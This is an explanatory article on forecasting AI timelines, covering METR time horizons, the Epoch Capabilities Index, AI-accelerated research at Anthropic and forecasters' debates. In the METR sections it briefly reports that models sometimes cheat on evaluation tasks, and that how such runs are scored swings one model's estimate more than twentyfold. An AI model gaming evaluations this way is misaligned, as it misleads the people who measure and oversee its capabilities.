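# How to forecast AI timelines when progress is measured but the remaining distance to advanced capability is unknown

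## Why does the speed of AI progress not give an arrival date?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters most often choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Their dates vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites leaders of AI companies who expect AGI within one to four years, prediction markets and computing-based models that centre on the 2030s, and a large survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for a similar target.

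Much of this spread has little to do with how fast AI is improving. Researchers track that speed with progress measures, which they recalculate for each new model. A well-known one is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both accept METR's figures and still disagree about the remaining distance, or how much further AI has to go.

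### Fast and far at once

In late 2024, Steve Newman, a programmer whose startup Writely became Google Docs, called the choice between "AI is advancing fast" and "AGI is far off" a false dichotomy. Both could be true, he wrote, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. His essay *AI is Racing Forward*, published in his newsletter Second Thoughts, began with a remark by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that eyeballing the rate of improvement pointed to AGI by 2026 or 2027. Critics replied that AI had hardly advanced since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Newman thought both camps were arguing about speed alone.

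Newman thought the remaining distance was long mainly because of how researchers test AI. They use self-contained tasks with clear right answers, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train on. Rising scores therefore measure progress on the part of human work that suits AI best. His examples of work the tests leave out were managing a room of third-graders, plotting a tight novel and sorting out an underperforming team. Nobody could yet hand such work to an AI, so nobody knew what difficulties it held. He added that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, owed that skill to a new training method rather than greater size. He expected that people would have to make several more such breakthroughs before AI could take the lead in improving itself.

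Newman conceded that none of this proves AGI is far away. A reader commented under the essay that several of the examples test access and authority more than intelligence, because an AI with a team's email and chat history might diagnose the team's problems quite well. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but it weakens the argument less, because nobody had tested how well an AI would do with such access.

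Parts of the 2024 picture are now out of date. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) reports that programmers discovered in December 2025 that they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out substantial projects alone, and that the best models now often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Newman had mentioned that AI wrote 25% of new code at Google, and presumed that most of it was routine. Anthropic now puts the figure for its own code at 80%. Wiblin also saw no progress on the supposed blockers, such as learning on the job, before the jump in ability. More computing, more data and more reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) seem to have been enough, which counts against Newman's expectation that the next big gains would require new techniques.

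He made a more testable forecast in 2023, when he argued that AI was highly unlikely to be able to replace 99% of remote jobs within four years. He was commenting as snewman in an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. His sample task was a software project that takes a person a week. He wrote that language models lacked long-term memory and had no training in drafting, exploring and revising, and he saw no reason to think workarounds would suffice. A working week is still beyond the range that Wiblin gives for METR's tasks. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on easily checked software work at around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks, which is well over a week. So AI became able to do tasks like his sample sooner than he expected, at least where the work is easy to check, but his claim about 99% of remote jobs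 has not been proved wrong.

Newman's view has also changed. In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) described a slow path with no transformative impact through 2035 and a fast one with AGI by 2028. That August, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he wrote that current systems were not AGI but that he did not know why. He suggested that memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight might be missing, though all of these were debatable. He also suspected that people discount the extra skills a month-long project requires compared with a day-long one because they understand those skills poorly. In November, *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described small teams of programmers who use AI tools to improve their AI tools. He had thought that full automation of software engineering was years away, and he now called his confidence "shaken, but not yet broken".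 The teams were working on small, new projects, as far as he knew, and tended to choose tasks that suited their tools.

In spring 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, Newman still held that the models are amazing and AGI is far off, though "far" might now mean five years. Speaking figuratively, he gave Anthropic's model Mythos 300 points for its skill at finding security flaws, compared with about 50,000 for the whole range of human ability. He admitted that he found it frustratingly hard to think of good examples of what AI still cannot do, and that this made him worry he was wrong.

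The distinction between speed and distance still holds, even though Newman's estimate of the distance has shrunk a good deal. The distinction doesn't imply any particular distance, so someone who expects AGI next year can accept it in full.

### The arithmetic

If speed stays constant, the time left is

$$T = \frac{D}{v}$$

where $D$ is the remaining distance and $v$ the speed, both on the same progress measure. Many of these measures grow exponentially, so the natural unit is the doubling. Suppose that a target lies 12 doublings away. At one doubling every four months the wait is four years, and at one every seven months it is seven years. If the target lies 36 doublings away, the same two speeds give 12 and 21 years.

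Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log T = \log D - \log v$$

If the errors in the two terms are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log T) = \mathrm{Var}(\log D) + \mathrm{Var}(\log v)$$

Suppose a forecaster knows the speed to within a factor of 1.3 and the distance only to within a factor of 10, with the same confidence in both ranges. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.26, which squares to 0.07, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, which squares to 5.30. Distance therefore accounts for 5.30 of the total 5.37, or about 99% of the variance in the answer. If the central estimate is ten years, the range runs from about one year to about a century. Knowing the speed exactly would barely change that range, but knowing the distance to within a factor of 3 would narrow it to between about three and 31 years.

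A factor of 1.3 may understate the uncertainty about speed. Wiblin reports that METR's doubling time has dropped from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. With 1.75 in place of 1.3, distance still contributes 94% of the variance. The result depends more on the factor of 10 for distance, which is an assumption. If a forecaster were sure of the distance to within a factor of 2, distance would contribute only about 60%, and better measurement of speed would be well worth having. Distance therefore contributes nearly all the variance only for forecasters who are very uncertain about $D$.

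Forecasters' changing estimates suggest that most of them know the speed of progress but not the remaining distance. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected dates came closer in late 2024 and early 2025, receded in the second half of 2025 and came closer again in early 2026, while AI kept getting a bit more useful every month. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Swings that large are hard to explain by new measurements of speed, so forecasters were presumably revising their estimates of the distance or following the general mood.

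### When the speed changes

Nothing requires the speed to stay constant. Wiblin's preferred measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, blends results on 40 tests from many fields. It rose at a roughly steady rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster after September 2024. With a changing speed, arrival comes when accumulated progress equals the distance:

$$\int_0^T v(t)\,dt = D$$

The table shows this for three distances, each measured in years of progress at today's speed. The growth and decline rates are illustrative and compound continuously.

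| Distance, in years at today's speed | Constant speed | Speed grows 20% a year | Speed falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 5.5 years | never |
| 100 | 100 years | 15 years | never |

If progress accelerates, arrival times shorten much more for distant targets than for near ones, so a hundredfold range of distances becomes about a 17-fold range of times. If progress slows steadily, the range of times widens. With speed falling 10% a year, all future progress adds up to ten years' worth at today's speed, so AI never reaches a target that is ten or more years away at that speed. The 99% in the worked example assumes constant speed. If speed can change, its future course adds a large uncertainty that even an exact measurement of today's speed doesn't remove.

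The errors in distance and speed may also not be independent. Redwood Research notes that AI progress speeds up as AI becomes more useful for AI research. An observer who decides that AI is closer to the target than it had seemed should therefore also expect faster progress, so the two errors push the date in the same direction. In the worked example, this could increase the uncertainty from a factor of about 10 to as much as 13.

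### A target, a measure and a threshold

Estimating $D$ requires naming a target, choosing a measure that tracks progress toward it, and setting a threshold, the value of the measure that counts as arrival. People often quote a date without stating any of these.

The common targets of AI forecasts differ a lot. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The survey used a stricter target, high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that outperform people at every task. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so its date depends on how quickly people adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do. An automated coder is a much narrower target, defined as AI that a leading AI company would rather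 lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. Such a system might be very bad at running a classroom, so a forecaster can consistently expect an automated coder soon and AGI much later.

The survey shows how much a forecast can depend on its target. In 2023, researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those dates were 24 and 93 years away, even though the same AI progress was behind both answers. Not all of the gap reflects a difference in how far away the capabilities are. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, and that different framings of a single definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

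With a looser target, the remaining distance can be zero. *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, concludes that current models meet roughly the standard its author would have set for AGI in 2018, such as novel reasoning and planning. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), also says that AGI has arrived, because the models are general. Neither claim conflicts with Newman's facts. Amodei has also forecast more than one target. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that in 2023 he gave two or three years for a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He later forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The first target is much easier to meet, so meeting it would not show that the second forecast was right.

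The forecast date also depends on the choice of measure. Redwood Research's twentyfold gap is between time horizons on two sets of software tasks. A factor of twenty is a little over four doublings, which take about a year and a half at four months each. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the target, the doubling time and the threshold in hours, but give dates a year and a half apart because they tested the models on different tasks.

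The threshold is harder to justify than either of the other choices. METR can estimate a model's time horizon, but forecasters can't tell from that estimate how long a horizon an AI company would need before it could do without its engineers. Agreed definitions would remove some of the disagreement about dates, but Sarma and colleagues find that a substantial part would remain, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

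## How fast is AI improving, and how is that measured?

Most current figures for the speed of AI progress come from two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers built both to resist saturation, which occurs when systems score so high on a test that it no longer measures progress. The two use different methods and are prone to different errors.

### Timing tasks on people

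*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

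An AI model then attempts every task about six times, with software that lets it use tools, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If $t$ is the task's length in human time, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/4$.

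Suppose that the 50% horizon $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The 80% horizon is then four hours, the 90% horizon is under two hours, and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes. The 50% and 80% figures are close to METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which were at least 16 hours and about four hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks.

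A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can be much more or less likely. On tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

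METR measures the speed of progress by plotting the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If so, METR's tasks have now reached the length of the week-long project that Newman doubted in 2023.

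### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, has to solve a different problem. Few models have taken all of its tests, and a score of 20% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 60% on an easy one. Epoch therefore estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. It assumes that model $m$ scores on test $b$ about

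$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests they did take.

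Epoch AI's capability scale has an arbitrary zero and point size, which Epoch fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, and by then the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Individual scores are uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of about seven points, which is about half a year of progress at that rate.

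Saturation also weakens the index, though more slowly than it ruins a single test. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne notes from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview that most of the tests were below that model's level, which made its score more uncertain. A near-perfect result on an easy test barely shows how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires.

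In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's figures but doesn't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

### How well do we know the speed?

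The estimated doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's January 2026 table has estimates for three starting points, and the November update has a fourth figure. The last column uses the target from the earlier example, which is 12 doublings away.

| Trend in METR's 50% horizon | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019, January 2026 table | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 6.4 years |
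| From 2023, January 2026 table | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 4.3 years |
| From 2024, January 2026 table | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.9 years |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 3.6 years |

A later start makes sense if the pace of progress changed in 2024, and there is decent evidence that it did. Epoch AI found that the best index score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's horizon began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and on three of them the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. However, other curves fitted the individual measures about as well, and the fourth measure, built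 from a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

The level of the horizon is also uncertain, especially for the newest models. To estimate the 50% point well, METR needs tasks that a model often fails as well as tasks it often completes. Its older set contained few tasks longer than 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR began to warn that values above that length were unreliable. The estimate also depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on this choice. That is a factor of about 25, or more than four and a half doublings, which would take nearly a year and a half at the current pace.

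An error in the measured level of AI capability doesn't always affect the measured speed of improvement. METR's human testers were new to the code they worked on, so they took longer than people who already knew it. If this makes every task's length five times too long, every model's horizon is also five times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. The error would change the estimated distance to a target based on how long experienced staff take. It would change the measured speed only if familiarity with a project mattered more on long tasks than on short ones, which is quite plausible.

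AI performance might also improve at a different rate on METR's tasks than on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

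Applying METR's curve to these figures gives rough horizons, if we take the middle of each band as the task length. The 50% horizon grows from 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace would take about a year and a half to double. So the rate of progress on OpenAI's tasks depends on the reliability required, whereas METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks.

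This reconstruction is crude, since two points determine each curve, leaving none to test it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. He estimates it at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at nine. Researchers may be giving their agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, these figures are a reason not to apply METR's doubling time to work that must be reliable.

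### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the evidence that AI progress has sped up again since late 2025 comes from one company, Anthropic. Over 11 weeks starting in August 2026, a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team added that they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

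The main public estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details might help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

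The number 1.9 also depends on debatable choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

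It is also unclear whether Anthropic moved onto a steeper trend line or made one large jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope adds extra progress every year, while a jump adds it only once. Even under this reading, most of the acceleration remains. Neither this informal refit nor METR's own fit can settle the question, because both rely on the same few points.

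METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train the models. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This conflicts less with METR's claim about training compute than it seems to, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff without training larger models. It is therefore still unclear how much AI contributed, and most of the evidence that might settle this is in the redacted pages.

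It is also unclear whether the whole field has sped up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. On Epoch's index, the best public score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, barely above the two-year trend. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, replies that the acceleration appears only when one counts the stronger models that companies keep for internal use. If he is right, most forecasters cannot see the acceleration in the data they have.

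### Can AI keep speeding up its own development?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it understates how much AI already helps researchers. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), begins with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Its growth rate $g$ is the sum of growth in training compute, $g_c$, and growth from better algorithms, $g_s$. If the total doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by

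$$\frac{2g - g_c}{g_s} = 1 + \frac{g}{g_s}$$

If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now be improving three times as fast as before, and if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With computing unchanged, making progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The result is sensitive to the exponent. If labour's exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of progress would take about 16 times the labour instead of nine, and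 with 0.6 it would take about six times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to her figure. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, so they add little support. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) modelled merged code at Anthropic, and his model implies only that researchers' output has more than doubled, which some of his colleagues dispute.

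Progress could become much faster still if better models keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The loop will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing for the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more information. It also found that Anthropic's gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. People still have to direct and check the work, which could limit the speed-up until AI needs much less supervision.

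### Limits on chips, power and money

Training and experiments need chips, electricity and money, and none of these can multiply every few months for long. These limits also apply to AI-assisted research. On Cotra's assumptions, a hundredfold increase in research labour speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold if the computing power for experiments stays the same.

AI assistance is also becoming expensive. OpenAI estimates that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar. At the 90th percentile, spending more than doubled, to $23,000 a day. If the median kept growing at the same monthly rate for a year, it would exceed $600,000 a day. Prices could fall, and OpenAI may find the cost worthwhile for a while, but growth that fast has to stop fairly soon.

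Some of the recent gains may also be hard to repeat. When reinforcement learning took only a small share of training compute, developers could expand it many times over without adding much to the total. Once it takes a large share, it can't grow much faster than total compute. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, similarly suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence that such an increase doesn't explain the whole year's gains, though it may still explain Mythos.

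In a talk on the conference site AI Engineer, Joel Becker asked what would happen if growth in computing slowed around 2028. If the growth rate halved at the start of that year and growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2. Counting from November 2026, AI would still reach a target three doublings away in 11 months, before the slowdown began. A target ten doublings away would take almost five years instead of three, and one 20 doublings away would take nearly 11 years instead of six.

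## Who expects a short distance and who a long one, and why?

A slowdown in computing could delay AGI by months or by decades, depending on how far away AGI is, and forecasters have disagreed about that for years. In 2023 three researchers who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasting estimated how many years would pass before AI could do 99% of existing fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave 40. In *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue, they tried to work out why their answers differed so much.

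### What each of them thought was missing

Kokotajlo thought little was missing, since GPT-4 could already write code well. He doubted that a system equal to a remote OpenAI engineer thinking ten times as fast was ten years away, or needed 10,000 times as much training compute. People who expected a longer distance usually argued that some skills give slow feedback. Someone balancing a broom learns within a second whether a movement worked, but someone running a company may wait months or years to see whether a decision did. If AI could learn slow skills only from equally slow examples, training would need an enormous amount of compute.

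Kokotajlo expected that a huge number of short examples and far fewer long ones would be enough. He estimated roughly 100 trillion predictions of what comes next, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If each short example counts as one second of experience, each set totals 100 trillion seconds. If all 100 trillion examples had to be long, the total would be half a million times larger. So a disagreement about how AI learns can change the estimated distance by that factor.

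Cotra had come to largely accept this view of training, but she saw two weaknesses that would take more computing and tinkering to overcome. Models learned poorly from new information, and they behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Humans can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting antelope, and she saw nothing like that flexibility in language models. She didn't think either weakness ruled out powerful AI, since models already knew a great deal and could keep written notes. She was also wary because the useful products of 2023 were only about as good as those she had expected for 2021.

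Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed less than their medians of 13 and four years suggest. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would reach the target within three or four years, and Kokotajlo gave about 50%. During those years, companies could expand training quickly simply by spending more. After that, they would need new data centres and chip factories, and progress would slow. If AI is still slightly short of the target when progress slows, the wait becomes much longer, so a modest difference in the estimated distance can move the median by a decade.

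Erdil had a different reason for expecting a long wait. He was unsure about the model Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on, in which the date depends mainly on how much training compute AGI needs and when companies will have it. He gave a 50% chance that this model included most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure of it he would roughly agree with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no clear path to AGI. He couldn't say what AI lacked and thought any specific guess would probably be wrong, though he found it odd that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

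Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years and not 300, or three. Erdil replied that he was giving the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He saw a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. These odds nearly match a simple curve,

$$P(T > t) = \frac{40}{40 + t}$$

where $T$ is the wait in years. It gives 50% at 40 years, 35% at 75 and 19% at 175. It also leaves a 9% chance that the wait is shorter than Kokotajlo's four years. Erdil didn't use this formula, but its only adjustable number is a typical timescale, and he said that a forecaster has to pick one somehow. Someone who picked ten years would get a median of ten years by the same reasoning. His 40 years therefore expressed ignorance about the distance more than an estimate of it.

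The forecasters also differed over how much to allow for delays. Erdil would multiply a forecast, because hard projects take longer than people expect. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a plan step by step, but that nobody would halve the slope of a solar-power trend to allow for them. This is a good defence of estimates of speed, but it works less well for distance, because a trend line doesn't show where the target lies. Kokotajlo still had to judge which point on the line would amount to a remote engineer, and that judgement is open to the error he described. He could easily picture success in 2025, and he partly allowed for the error by doubling the wait, which gave him 2027.

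AI companies have grown faster than Erdil pictured. In his median scenario, individual companies might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was already $47 billion in May 2026. But Erdil had expected AI to be valuable long before it could replace people, so the revenue alone doesn't refute his view that the distance is long.

### What two rival camps agreed on in 2025

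In 2025 Erdil still expected a long wait. By then he and Tamay Besiroglu had left Epoch to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened with the case that AGI was another three decades away. Erdil had a similar discussion with Matthew Barnett on Epoch's own podcast, in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose author had not listened to the recording, Erdil expected AI to drive substantial economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting as an independent agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence.

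Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year, both teams described where they agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

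The two teams agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until it became strong AGI, because automating one part of a job leaves people to do the rest, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They all thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only just agreed. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland had medians of 2033 and 2035. In July, several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on and found none.

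The two sides disagree about what high test scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could beat every engineer on a software test and still be unable to replace them. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's team agrees that tests overstate AI's usefulness but thinks they overstate it by less, and treats some tests as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

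The two sides disagree because they have different views of how AI would acquire the missing abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from real-world feedback, which takes time. If they are right, AI has further to go and its progress can't speed up much. Kokotajlo's team expects automated research to remove most obstacles quickly, and thinks AI will probably stop making mistakes like the flight-booking one within ten years.

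One of their shared forecasts already looks too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. According to Wiblin, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known mathematics problem, in May 2026. This may not be what they meant by independent discovery, because it is a single result on a problem that mathematicians had already posed.

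### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil met again on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on far more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that its own abilities rise very rapidly. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that one would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%.

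Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, traced the difference to one idea, the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI keeps speeding up its own development for many orders of magnitude, even though the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. It might, for instance, fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. That period runs to November 2029, almost a year longer than the one in Patel's summary, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

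Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people need would disappear. For the chance of both steps happening in time to exceed 50%, each has to be fairly likely. For example, if the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 were 75%, the chance that the acceleration followed in time would have to exceed two-thirds.

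The targets have changed over the years, so the figures need some care.

| Year | Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median of 4 years, or about 2027 |
| 2023 | Erdil | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median of 40 years, or about 2063 |
| 2025 | Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | Median of 2030 |
| 2025 | Erdil | AGI | About three decades |
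| 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo | Explosion yielding AI above any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| 2026 | Erdil | Explosion yielding AI above any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Over three years, Erdil's median wait has fallen from 40 years to 14. The newer forecast is for full automation, which sounds at least as demanding as the earlier target of doing 99% of remote jobs, so an easier target is unlikely to explain the drop. Kokotajlo's dates moved back a little in 2025 and then forward again, so nearly all the convergence has come from Erdil. Both now say the remaining difference is not huge. To raise his probability of an explosion from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't.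 If he started from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely.

He also forecasts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil said he would move substantially towards the others if, by 2025, an AI trained on some kinds of game became decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour of play. Beating every game on Steam would satisfy that test only if the AI learned each one quickly. An AI that needed months of training on each game would show much less of the flexibility that Erdil thought was missing.

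### Four questions that divide forecasters

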